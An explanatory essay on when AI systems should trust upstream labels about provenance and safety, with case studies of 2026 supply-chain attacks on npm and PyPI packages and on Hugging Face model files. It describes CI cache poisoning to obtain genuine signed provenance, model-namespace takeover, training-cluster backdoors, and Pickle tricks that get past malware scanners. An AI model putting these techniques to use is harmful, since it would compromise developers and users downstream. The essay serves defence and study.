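# Whether AI components should trust upstream labels about a system's type, trustworthiness or provenance

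## What a label claims, and when checking it pays

Developers usually assemble an AI system from parts that other people made: trained models, software packages, online services, and agents, which are language models that act through software tools, often together with other agents. Each part comes with labels. A label is any statement attached to a system or its output about what it is, where it came from or how far to trust it, such as a name, a version number, a licence, a scan result or a list of skills. The issuer is whoever makes the statement. The supplier of a part is upstream, and the component that uses it is downstream. The downstream component can act on the label as it stands or check it first. Computer scientists were working on versions of this choice by the early 1990s, mostly for files and user accounts, but models and agents add difficulties of their own.

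Suppose a company builds an assistant for its accounts department. It downloads a model from a public hub, which lists the model's name and licence, a descriptive page called a model card, and a green mark from a malware scanner. It installs a package to load the model, with a name, a version number and its maintainer's signature. For hard questions, the assistant calls a larger model that the company rents over the internet, and each reply includes a field naming the model that supposedly wrote it. To pay an invoice, the assistant hands the job to a payments firm's agent, which presents a list of its skills and a token, data showing that a customer has authorised it to spend money.

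Nobody at the company saw the model being trained or the package being built, and nobody there can see the servers behind the rented service or the payments agent. The staff also couldn't inspect everything they do have. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a sample stack of 48 open-source projects of the sort companies run in production. The projects named 4,664 packages as direct requirements, and those pulled in others, for a total of 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code.

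### Type, trust and provenance

The labels in the accounts assistant make three kinds of claim. A type claim is about what a system is or can do, such as the agent's list of skills or the model name in the rented service's replies. A trust claim is that a system is safe, approved or authorised, as with the scanner's green mark and the payment token. A provenance claim is about who made a thing and from what. More generally, provenance is the record of where something came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. One label can combine several claims. For example, a model name that includes the developer's name and a parameter count covers both type and provenance.

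The distinction matters because claims about type, provenance and trustworthiness are tested differently. A receiver can often test a type claim directly, for example by giving an invoice-paying agent a dummy invoice and seeing whether it pays the right amount. A provenance claim is about past events, so the receiver has to rely on records or on traces those events left in the object. No single test shows that a model is safe, because one that is safe enough for sorting invoices may be a bad choice for approving loans. People also infer one kind of claim from another, most often assuming that a model is safe because a well-known laboratory made it.

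*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) also distinguishes between the things a label can describe. A model's identity lies in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. An agent's lies in its configuration, which consists of its instructions, tools and credentials. A running process has an identity too, usually a short-lived certificate, and so does a grant of authority from a person or organisation. Two agents can share weights and behave quite differently because their instructions differ, and one agent configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous processes. A correct label for the model therefore doesn't identify the agent the receiver is dealing with, and a correct label for the process doesn't establish what the agent inside it will do next.

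### Four questions about any label

A label can pass any one of four checks and fail the others: whether it is authentic (its stated issuer really made it), whether it is bound to the exact object it accompanies, whether it is true, and whether it is still current.

The usual tool for authenticity is the digital signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved particular data. The receiver still has to know whose key it is and that only the stated issuer can use it. The second condition often fails for agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. When a message is sent with a shared key, the receiver can tell that the sender had access to the key, but not which agent sent it.

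Binding is the link between a label and the thing it describes. A label can be bound to a file with a hash, a short number computed from the file that changes if the file changes. SLSA's *Software attestations*, a page from an industry framework for securing the way software is made, recommends identifying the object of a statement by its content hash. It treats a package name as a mutable locator, meaning that the same name can lead to different files at different times. The problem is worse for models, because operators often convert them before use. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. The converted model keeps its old name in everyday use, but its accuracy on some tasks measurably changes, so a test score for the original no longer describes the file that is running. A customer who rents a model has no file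 to hash and needs other evidence, such as a signed statement from the hardware.

A signature over a bare file is also ambiguous. SLSA describes it as conveying a single bit, and signer and receiver have to agree beforehand whether that bit means "I made this" or "I consider this fit for use". An attestation avoids the ambiguity because it is a signed statement that spells out a claim about how something was built or what is running, and identifies the subject, usually by hash. The signature then shows only who made the statement. A well-made attestation therefore establishes authenticity and binding and makes the issuer's claim clear, but it doesn't show that the claim is true.

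*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the standard for digital credentials published by the web standards body W3C, defines verification as establishing that a credential is an authentic and current statement of its issuer. It adds: "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." The receiver decides whether to rely on the claims in a separate step, called validation, by applying its own rules about which issuers to trust for which claims. How the receiver does this is outside the standard's scope.

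A label's truth is harder to check for a trained model than for an ordinary program. If a developer publishes source code and the build process is repeatable, an outsider can rebuild the program and compare hashes, and a mismatch is a sign of tampering. Training is not repeatable in this way, because the order in which graphics processors schedule their work, and the resulting rounding errors, lead to different weights each time, even with the same procedure on the same machines. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a hash therefore authenticates the model file but not the process that produced it. They describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. The model still has a complete and valid chain of attestations. They propose using hashes to check the steps that are repeatable,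 such as data preparation and quantisation, and relying on attestation only for training. This makes the unverifiable part smaller and easier to see, but training, the step their attacker compromised, remains unverifiable.

A label can also be true when it is issued and become false later. A malware scan from March is no evidence about a technique that researchers first recognised in June, even if the file and its hash are the same. The provider of a rented model can also replace the model without changing its name. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) gave every statement a lifetime, so a conclusion drawn from several statements expires as soon as any of them does. Their design also uses two issuers. A highly secure issuer, kept off the network, signs long-lived certificates, and an online issuer countersigns them for short periods. The receiver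 needs both signatures. An intruder who captures the online issuer can delay the withdrawal of a certificate but cannot create a new one.

### From "A says s" to s

The gap between an authentic label and a true one has a precise form in the logic that Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1992), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, devised for deciding who may do what on a network of computers. Their logic has principals, which can be people, machines or cryptographic keys, and it writes "A says s" when principal A makes the statement s. Nothing about s follows from this alone. To get from "A says s" to s, the receiver needs another premise, "A controls s", which the logic defines as

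(A says s) ⊃ s

or in words, "if A says s, then s". It expresses trust in A on the truth of s. A signature can supply the evidence for "A says s". The premise "A controls s" has to come from the receiver.

Trust in this sense depends on what is being claimed as well as who is claiming it. A company can sensibly accept a scanning firm's word that a model file contains no known malware, yet give no weight to the same firm's opinion of how well the model does accounting. In practice, people tend to judge everything an issuer signs by its general reputation.

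The statement s in the formula may be a command, such as "delete this file", or a fact, such as "this key belongs to C", and the two cases differ a good deal. If the owner of a file asks a server to delete it, "A controls s" records the server's policy of obeying the owner, and once the server has established that the request is authentic, it has little left to check. The payment token in the accounts assistant is close to this case, because the customer makes the authorisation valid by giving it. If s is "this program contains no virus", then "A controls s" is a factual assumption about A's competence and honesty, and it may be false. Abadi and colleagues mention a computer that fetches its operating system over a network and needs a guarantee that the software is an authentic release and free of viruses. Their mechanism relies on restricting who can make a release. This ensures that the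 software is authentic, but it ensures that the software is free of viruses only if the people who make releases are careful and well-meaning.

Lampson and colleagues worked through the virus case for a real system. An authority computes the digest, or hash, of a program and signs a certificate stating that this digest belongs to a group named "trustedSW". Before loading a program, a machine computes the digest again, looks for the certificate, and refuses the program if it finds none. Every step after the signing is mechanical and reliable. Any check for viruses must happen before the signing, and the certificate contains no evidence of how thorough that check was.

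Labels often reach the receiver second-hand. In the logic, "B quoting A says s" means that B says that A says s. This does not show that A said it, since B could be mistaken or lying, as Lampson and colleagues remark. A model card that reports an outside laboratory's test score has this form. To believe the score, the receiver must trust the card's writer about what the laboratory found and the laboratory about the model. Each further relay adds another party to trust. If five parties in a row each pass a report on correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the report arrives intact about 77% of the time. A signature from the original issuer removes most of this problem, because the receiver can be just as confident that the signer made a signed message even after fetching it from an untrusted place.

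### Accept, authenticate or check

A receiver can accept a label as it comes, accept it only if it passes authentication, or make an independent check. Authentication confirms that the stated issuer made the label and, where the format allows, that the label belongs to this object and has not expired. An independent check is a test, run by the receiver or someone it chooses, that does not rely on the issuer's claim.

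The best reason to accept labels without checking them is that most are accurate, and checking everything costs more than the rare failure. At an assumed $5 per check, one pass over the 11,508 packages in the stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured would cost about $57,500, and new versions would add to that.

Authentication takes comparatively little effort, a program can do it without human help, and it keeps out impostors. It also leaves a record of who vouched for what. It can fail if the issuer is dishonest, careless or no longer in control of the key. According to SLSA, its controls cannot directly stop a producer who sets out to harm users, so consumers should find some other basis for trusting the organisations they take software from. Otsuka and colleagues add that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model can give different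 outputs to the same input.

Independent checking can expose a label that is authentic but false. However, it takes time and money, sometimes rejects good parts, and misses some bad ones. Misses are a particular worry with models because nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights, as an engineer can in principle do by reading a program. A check therefore has to run the model on a sample of inputs, which may not include the ones that matter.

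### When a check pays

The logic of "says" and "controls" treats trust as all or nothing. A receiver with a budget needs degrees, and a little probability supplies them. Let q be the share of bad items among everything on offer, b the chance that a bad item carries the good label, and g the chance that a good item carries it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a labelled item is bad is

p = qb / (qb + (1 − q)g)

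The same relation is easier to use in odds form. Before anyone looks at the label, the odds that an item is bad are q to 1 − q, and the label multiplies them by b/g. That ratio contains all the label's information. If bad items obtain the label as easily as good ones, the ratio is one and the label has no value, however strong its cryptography.

Now let L be the loss from using a bad item and V the value lost by rejecting a good one. Accepting a labelled item unchecked costs pL on average. Suppose a check costs c, catches a share d of the bad items and wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones. With the check, the receiver pays c every time, still suffers p(1 − d)L from the bad items that slip through, and loses (1 − p)fV in good items turned away. Subtracting one total from the other gives the condition under which checking is the cheaper course:

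p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·V

Suppose 1% of items are bad, and 30% of the bad items and 95% of the good ones carry the label. The check costs $5, catches 90% of bad items and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, which are worth $200 each. Then p, the chance that a labelled item is bad, is about 0.32%, and the check pays if a bad item would cost the receiver more than about $5,230. A hobbyist would skip the check, but the accounts department would run it because its assistant can send money.

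| Assumption | Chance that the item is bad (p) | Loss above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of bad items carry the label | 0.32% | $5,230 |
| Receiver ignores the label | 1.00% | $1,660 |
| Attackers can always obtain the label | 1.05% | $1,570 |
| Authentication has cut the 30% to 10% | 0.11% | $15,700 |
| 30% carry the label, but the check catches only two thirds of those | 0.32% | $7,060 |

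If attackers can always obtain the label, so that b = 1, the break-even loss falls to about $1,570, slightly below the figure for a receiver who ignores labels. Every bad item then carries the label, while 5% of good items do not, so a labelled item is slightly more likely to be bad than an average item. Attackers have more reason to obtain a label the more receivers act on it, so a value of b measured last year may be too low today.

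The same rule applies to authentication, a very cheap check that catches only forgeries. Suppose that two thirds of the bad items with the good label have a forged one, and that testing the signature costs one cent and never rejects a good item. The test is then worth its cost if accepting a bad item would lose more than about $5. Removing the forgeries lowers p to 0.11% and raises the break-even loss for the $5 check from $5,230 to about $15,700. This is the strongest argument for authenticating first, but it depends on the assumption about forgeries. If the labels on bad items come instead from issuers who were deceived or complicit, the signature test removes none of those items, and the break-even loss for the $5 check stays at $5,230.

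False alarms account for most of the cost of the $5 check. Rejecting good items costs about $10 per item checked, and only about one alarm in eighteen concerns a bad item. Halving the false-alarm rate would lower the break-even loss to about $3,490, roughly the same as making the check free. The cost also depends on binding. A receiver who has checked a file can recognise it later by its hash and spread the $5 over every later use, while a check on a rented model shows only how the service behaved at the time.

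The detection rate d in the rule must be the rate among bad items that already carry the good label, which can be much lower than the rate among all bad items. A receiver may run the same scanning software that the hub used to award its green mark. A buyer may test a model on the same public questions that the supplier used for its score, and an attacker may try a file against the popular scanners before uploading it. In each case, the check tends to miss the same bad items that the label missed. Suppose 300 of 1,000 bad items have obtained the label, and a check catches 200 of those and all 700 of the others. It catches 90% of the bad items overall, as advertised, but only 67% of the labelled ones, which raises the break-even loss from $5,230 to about $7,060. A check that caught the 700 and none of the 300 would still score 70% in a trial on all the bad items, but it would be useless to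 a receiver who had already turned away everything without the label.

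## Signed packages that turned out to be malicious

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages belonging to TanStack, an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries for web applications. Each version came with a valid signed record that correctly listed TanStack's own repository and release process as the source, so anyone who checked the record before installing would have found nothing wrong.

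TanStack distributes its packages through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. Developers download one of the affected packages more than 12 million times a week, according to the security firm Socket, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The malware collected passwords and keys from any machine that installed it, according to *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities. The malware also published infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained, and the campaign soon reached software for building AI systems.

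### How build provenance works

Build provenance is an attestation of the source code and build process that produced a package. Developers have traditionally published packages with a long-lived password called a token, and anyone who stole it could publish from anywhere. Provenance lets receivers notice when a package did not come from the project's usual process.

TanStack keeps its source code on GitHub, whose automation service builds and publishes the packages on temporary machines. A file called a workflow lists the steps. A package gets its provenance, and a receiver checks it, as follows:

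1. When the release workflow runs, GitHub can issue it an identity token. This is a short-lived signed message stating which repository, workflow and branch the run belongs to.
2. The build software creates a new pair of cryptographic keys and sends the public one, with the token, to Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that workflow for a few minutes.
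3. The build software writes a statement containing the package's hash, the repository, the workflow and the branch. It signs the statement and throws the private key away.
4. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log, to which it can add entries but from which it cannot quietly remove them. The log shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. It also lets a project look for signatures made in its name.
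5. The receiver computes the hash of the downloaded package, checks it against the signed statement, verifies the certificate and log entry, and compares the repository and workflow with the ones it expects.

npm also accepts an identity token from GitHub in place of a password, an arrangement called trusted publishing. A maintainer tells npm once which workflow may publish a package, and from then on nobody has to store a publishing password or a signing key. The arrangement is only as good as the assumption that the project's intended code, and no other, can use the token during a run.

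### How the attacker obtained a genuine label

TanStack's founder, Tanner Linsley, wrote an account of the attack the same day, available as traeai's *Postmortem*. Like most open-source projects, TanStack lets strangers propose changes to its code, and some of its automated jobs ran on these proposals without a maintainer's approval. On the morning of 11 May, one such job ran the attacker's code, which left files in a cache, a store of reusable files that speeds up later builds. The release workflow used the same cache. At 11:31 UTC the attacker removed all changes from the proposal and closed it, but the files stayed in the cache.

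Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the cached files, and the attacker's code took the run's identity token and published a malicious version of each package directly to npm at 19:20. A second run, started by another legitimate fix, published a second malicious version of each at 19:26. The attacker's code had broken the project's tests, so both runs failed and the workflow skipped its own publishing step. The attacker never stole an npm password or got the malicious code into the main branch.

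The provenance was genuine, but the attacker forged the author name on the commit (the recorded change to the source) that contained the attack code. The name given was "claude", an identity that Linsley says the attacker made up. Forging it took no skill, because the version-control software accepts any author name.

### What the provenance contained

SLSA's analysis of the incident lists what the attestations on the malicious packages contained. All of that information was true, but it didn't support the conclusions that receivers tend to draw from it.

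| Claim in the provenance | True? | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The builder was a machine hosted by GitHub | Yes | The machine ran only code that TanStack had chosen |
| The repository was TanStack/router | Yes | Everything in the package came from the source code there |
| The workflow was the release workflow on the main branch | Yes | The code passed the tests and the workflow's publishing step released it |

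GitHub's token and Sigstore's certificate supported the claim that each package came from a run of TanStack's release workflow, and that claim was correct. The packages therefore differ from the usual example of an authentic label that makes a false claim. Receivers needed to know whether TanStack's maintainers had meant to release this code, and nobody had signed a statement about that.

Checking the label more strictly would not have helped. SLSA generally advises receivers to require a particular builder and repository instead of accepting any valid attestation, but acknowledges that the malicious packages would have passed this check too, because they came from the expected builder, repository and workflow.

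### The dispute over "Build Level 3"

Several reports said that the packages had reached SLSA Build Level 3, the framework's highest level for builds. Infosecurity Magazine attributes this claim to StepSecurity, a security firm that analysed the attack. If that were right, the strongest grade of provenance would have failed.

Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce the package and authenticate the provenance, which ties the package to its source repository. Level 3 also requires isolation between builds, so that one build cannot place false entries in a cache that another uses, access the secrets used to sign the provenance, or influence the environment of a later build.

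SLSA rejects the description. It puts npm's provenance at Level 2 and says the attack broke all three isolation rules, so a platform that enforced them would have stopped it. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the facts in Linsley's account support its argument. The attacker's files reached the release through a shared cache, and the attacker's code could access the identity token once inside the run.

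The mistake is easy to make because a receiver can't tell the level from a valid signature alone. The provenance identifies the builder, but the receiver has to find out separately what that builder guarantees. If a security firm can get this wrong while studying an attack, an ordinary developer probably can too.

Level 3 would also leave part of the problem unsolved. SLSA notes that GitHub's current route to that level requires developers to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so receivers have to trust whoever controls the shared one. Isolation also doesn't protect against malicious code that is already in the source. Both SLSA and StepSecurity say that provenance identifies the process that made a package but cannot show that the process did what its owners intended.

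### Mistral AI and Guardrails AI

SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages across the whole campaign. SafeDep, a security firm, counts more than 400 affected package versions on npm, plus at least two packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python. Both PyPI packages it names are used to build AI applications.

Mistral AI, the French developer of language models, reported ten malicious versions of the packages that customers use to call its models (Mistral, 2026). Nine were versions of three npm packages and did nothing, because the malicious code referred to a missing file. The tenth, version 2.4.6 of the Python package, stole credentials whenever a program on a Linux machine loaded it. The malicious releases stayed online for roughly three hours. Mistral traced the incident to a developer's infected device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure.

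The Python release lacked the convincing but misleading provenance records that TanStack's packages had. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) states that the upload bypassed the normal release process and that Mistral's repository contained no version tag, commit or workflow run for 2.4.6. A receiver who looked for any of these would have had good reason to refuse the package.

The other Python package came from Guardrails AI, which makes a framework for building AI applications. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker published a malicious version at about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May, and researchers identified it within about two hours. Gurucul, relaying the project's advisory, reports that the attacker had stolen an employee's GitHub token and used it to run the organisation's workflows, which exposed the secrets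 needed to publish.

Outsiders also found the TanStack malware. A researcher posted a full technical description at about 19:50 UTC, 30 minutes after the first batch of uploads and 24 minutes after the second. The postmortem rounds this to 20 minutes and is inconsistent about who found the malware. The first report listed 14 of the 42 affected packages. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases, and it took until about 21:00 to scan all 295 of its packages and confirm which were affected. It could not withdraw most of the malicious versions, because npm does not let maintainers remove a package that other packages depend on. Only npm's security team could remove them, which added hours.

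Detection may have been even faster for Mistral's npm packages. The attacker's worm uploaded them at 22:45 UTC, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026). OSV's *MAL-2026-3432* (2026), the public malware record for one of the packages, is dated 15 minutes later, at 23:00, and its sources include an automated scanner run by Amazon.

These times depend partly on the attacker's mistakes. Linsley thinks TanStack was lucky because the broken tests drew attention and the attacker had copied a published technique that researchers recognised. He says a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

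### The LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs call language models from many providers, had a different kind of failure. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI without going through the project's release workflow. The company believes the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner it ran on its own software. It says the versions were online for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads.

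LiteLLM then adopted trusted publishing and rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger security checks. On 21 October, according to LiteLLM, that process "built, signed and published" a malicious version. The March attack had bypassed the official release process, which a receiver could have discovered by comparing the package with the source. The October attacker used the official process, as the TanStack attacker had, so the malicious version carried LiteLLM's signature. The company has since replaced its stored signing key with short-lived keys like those used by Sigstore. This removes the risk of someone stealing the stored key, but the TanStack attack did not require one.

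### What provenance was still good for

SLSA's main defence of provenance is that it stops other attacks. In one common attack, someone registers an impostor package and hopes that a company's software installs it instead of the real one. The impostor cannot obtain provenance from the real repository, so receivers who require it are safe from this attack. The same requirement would catch an upload made with a stolen password, as long as the project normally publishes provenance and receivers treat its absence as a warning. LiteLLM's users could not have used this check in March, because the project had not yet adopted trusted publishing.

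Provenance also helps investigators after an attack by pointing them to a particular workflow. TanStack tied all 84 uploads to two workflow runs, so it could rule out a stolen npm password and concentrate on how foreign code had got into those runs. The identity token's short life also limited what the attacker could do with it later, whereas a thief can still use a stolen traditional publishing token weeks afterwards.

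Another clue in the build service's records was that the packages had appeared on npm during runs that ended in failure, which should never happen in a normal release. SLSA says that an alert for this would have caught the attack within minutes, but that the standard tools for checking provenance do not check whether a run succeeded. Such an alert would take a project very little effort to add, but it would miss an attacker who left the tests working.

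### Rebuilding and inspecting packages

A more thorough check is to rebuild the package independently from its public source. The rebuilder's machines would not have had the poisoned cache, so the result would have differed from the published package. A rebuild tests whether the package matches its source, which the provenance could not establish. It requires a repeatable build and money for the machines. Few organisations could do this for thousands of packages, and SLSA says that few can even verify all the existing attestations themselves. It suggests that a trusted verifier could verify them once and publish a signed summary. Receivers would then depend on the verifier's care, as they already depend on the signer's care when they accept a signed model file or an agent's signed description of itself.

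Inspecting what a package contains and does takes less work, and is how researchers usually find this kind of malware. The malicious TanStack versions included a scrambled 2.3-megabyte file missing from the package's declared contents, and they required another package that did not exist on npm. Neither clue depends on who signed the release. The OSV entry also suggests telling npm not to run packages' installation scripts, which would have blocked this malware. That setting would not have stopped the malicious code in the Mistral package, which ran when a program loaded the package, and it can break legitimate packages that need their scripts.

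Inspection mainly takes people's time. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies on outside researchers to scan them. Reports from its most trusted volunteers can trigger an automatic quarantine. This happened with telnyx, a package compromised by the attackers behind the March LiteLLM releases. Even so, quarantining telnyx took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM. With a lower threshold for automatic quarantine, PyPI would block malicious packages sooner but would also cut off more users of harmless ones.

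### Pinning and waiting

A receiver that doesn't install new releases automatically can avoid a malicious one without having to detect it. Pinning prevents automatic updates by recording the exact version of each package a project uses, preferably with its hash, so that the installer refuses anything else. By PyPI's figures, LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, or some 260,000 times over the 152 minutes of exposure. The malicious versions were downloaded 119,000 times, about 46% of that total, which is consistent with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations were not pinned and took the latest version. LiteLLM's official server image, which used pinned packages, was unaffected.

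Pinning a package by version number alone gives weak protection. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen password could add a new file to an old, trusted release on PyPI. Seth Larson of PyPI, quoted by Willison, says the registry now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and that no attacker is known to have used the gap. Pinning the hash would have exposed the new file. But a hash only guarantees that the package is the one the developer first recorded, so a developer who updated TanStack at 19:30 on 11 May would have recorded the malware's hash.

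Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically. Someone has to decide when to update the packages the team chose and their dependencies. If nobody does, the pinned versions gradually accumulate known vulnerabilities.

Updating is safer after a delay. PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore releases less than, say, three days old. This would have kept out all the malicious releases described here, since researchers or the projects themselves exposed every one within a day. It would also have held back few legitimate updates for TanStack's users at the time, because most of the affected packages had not had one since 15 March.

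For other packages, waiting helps if a new release is malicious and someone exposes it during the wait, but does harm if the release fixes a vulnerability that an attacker uses against the system in that time. If both attacks would do equal damage, waiting is safer when the first case is more likely than the second. For a server open to the internet, the chance of the second can be high in the days after a serious vulnerability becomes public, because attackers can read the announcement too.

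The usual answer is to exempt security fixes from the wait, as Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update packages automatically, do by default. That lowers s, but the tools then rely on another label, the one that marks a release as a security fix. A fix without that label still has to wait, and an attacker who got a malicious release labeled as a security fix would avoid the wait.

Waiting also helps only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime. Security firms scan new packages whether or not anyone installs them, so much of this scanning would continue if every developer waited three days. But PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users, and such reports would become rarer if nobody installed new releases early. An attacker who knew that most developers waited three days could also write malware that stayed inactive for four days.

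## Model files on a public hub: names, scan results and signatures

Developers get trained models much as they get software packages, using a program that requests files by name from a public service. The main service for models is Hugging Face, which has more than 2.5 million models and 13 million users, according to *ShadowPickle* (2026), a study of ways to get malicious files past model scanners. When the accounts department's assistant downloads its model from Hugging Face, it may rely on the model's name, the hub's scan result and, if the publisher provides one, a signature.

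### Names that strangers can take over

Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's account name and a model name, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. Two accounts can't share a name at the same time, but once a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a model under the old model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed how an attacker could use this to get malicious files downloaded by any program that still contains the old reference.

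If a publisher deletes its account, downloads fail until somebody takes the name, so developers have a chance to notice. They get no such warning when a publisher moves a model to another account, because the hub redirects requests for the old name to the new one and programs keep working. Suppose a company buys the publisher, moves its models and closes the old account. The redirect works until an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same title. The next download then fetches the attacker's model without any error, because that model takes precedence over the redirect.

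Saraf and Balassiano, of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers run models straight from Hugging Face, and puts a green check mark beside those that Google has verified will run there. Some of the models with check marks came from publishers who had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to its container. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them a foothold in the customer's Azure environment. The researchers removed the malicious code after these demonstrations.

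Google's check mark was accurate when Google awarded it, but it was attached to a name, so it stayed in place when the files behind the name changed. It meant only that the model would run, though a customer could easily take it for a sign of safety. Since the researchers' report in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocked their deployment. If the scan checks only for missing accounts, it will miss a name that somebody registers again before the next scan.

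Saraf and Balassiano also found that thousands of open-source projects use names open to takeover, sometimes in default settings that users never see. Other catalogues, including Google's Kaggle, copy models from Hugging Face, so a developer could receive an attacker's files without ever visiting Hugging Face.

Pinning a model by hash, as developers do with packages, also protects them if an attacker takes over the model's name. Each model on Hugging Face is a repository in the version-control system Git, and each saved version has an identifier, called a commit hash, that depends on its contents. A developer can request a model by both name and commit hash. The attacker cannot in practice produce different files with the same hash, so the download fails instead of fetching the wrong model.

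The developer has to give the hash, because the setting also accepts a branch name, such as "main", which the account's owner can point at new files at any time. Pinning also can't bring back a model that its publisher has deleted. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and verifying the model, then keeping a copy in the company's own storage, which protects against both deletion and takeover.

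### Why loading a model can run code

A correct name and hash don't protect a user if the publisher's file is itself malicious, and some model files can attack a computer as soon as a program loads them. Many of these use Pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A Pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which can import and call functions from Python's libraries and alter existing objects. An ordinary model file uses these abilities to reassemble its weights, but a malicious one can use them to run any operating-system command the attacker chooses. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the discovery in February 2024 of roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code in this way.

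Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 Pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Hugging Face scans such files with PickleScan and other programs. PickleScan reads a file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they import with lists of safe and dangerous ones. But the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Loading some image-recognition models requires getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, but an attacker can use it too.

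A scanner can also miss the dangerous function entirely. The software that loads a model may unpack archives that the scanner cannot, so the scanner doesn't check the instructions inside them. Qin and colleagues found another gap, involving Pickle's extension registry, a table that lets a file refer to a function by number. A malicious file can change the table and then call a dangerous function without naming it.

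### Misses and false alarms

Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 685 Pickle-based files that they classed as benign and for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. They also tested the scanners on malicious files that exploit the archive and registry gaps.

| Scanner | Benign files it could read | False alarms among those | Archive attacks | Registry attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.5% | 0% | Read none | Missed all |
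| PickleScan | 98.4% | 22.8% | Read none | Flagged all |
| Fickling | 99.6% | 99.4% | Read none | Read none |

PickleScan's overall miss rate in the study is 0%, but that figure excludes files the scanner could not read, including all the archive attacks. Those files are as dangerous to a receiver as missed ones unless the receiving program refuses files whose scans fail. On the hub, the 685 files without a valid result make up about 7% of the Pickle-based files in the survey. One of them, from IBM, had 2.6 million downloads a month. A program that blocked only files labeled "unsafe" would accept it.

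The hub's warnings were also unreliable in this sample. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues classed all 21 "unsafe" files as benign. The sample contains only popular repositories, where a malicious file is unlikely to last long, and the labels may be more accurate for obscure uploads. But users have little reason to heed a warning that appears on a third of popular files, and many seem to ignore it, since the most popular model with an "unsafe" label had 600,000 downloads a month.

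DITTO, a scanner that Qin and colleagues propose, follows a model file's instructions step by step without running the dangerous ones and considers how the file uses each function. In a test on 959 benign and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. The tool's developers ran the test on files they had assembled and reported it in a preprint, so the result needs independent confirmation.

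The false-alarm rate matters even more on a hub than in this test, because malicious files are much rarer there. Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious and a scanner catches every malicious file. At DITTO's false-alarm rate, users would see about seven false alarms for each real one. PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 benign files in the study, a rate that would produce about 250 false alarms for each real one.

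Researchers sometimes rely on the hub's scan results too. *ShadowPickle* confirmed that its benign test files were benign partly by checking that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged them. If those scanners had missed a malicious file, it could have entered the test set labelled as benign, and a better scanner's correct detection would have been counted as a false alarm.

### Formats that cannot run code

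A receiver can avoid much of this by limiting what a file can do. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has a loading mode that permits only functions on an approved list. The limit applies when the file is loaded, so it doesn't depend on an earlier scan, but it also blocks some benign models. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, another restricted loader, failed to load 51 of 252 benign models in its own evaluation. The failures included 36 of the 51 models from YOLO, a family of object-detection models.

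The safetensors format goes further by leaving out instructions altogether. A file contains the model's weights as plain numbers, with a header that gives the name, type and shape of each block. Unless the loading software has a bug, nothing in the file can make the computer run a command, so the file doesn't need to be scanned for malicious instructions. GGUF, another common format, also restricts files to data.

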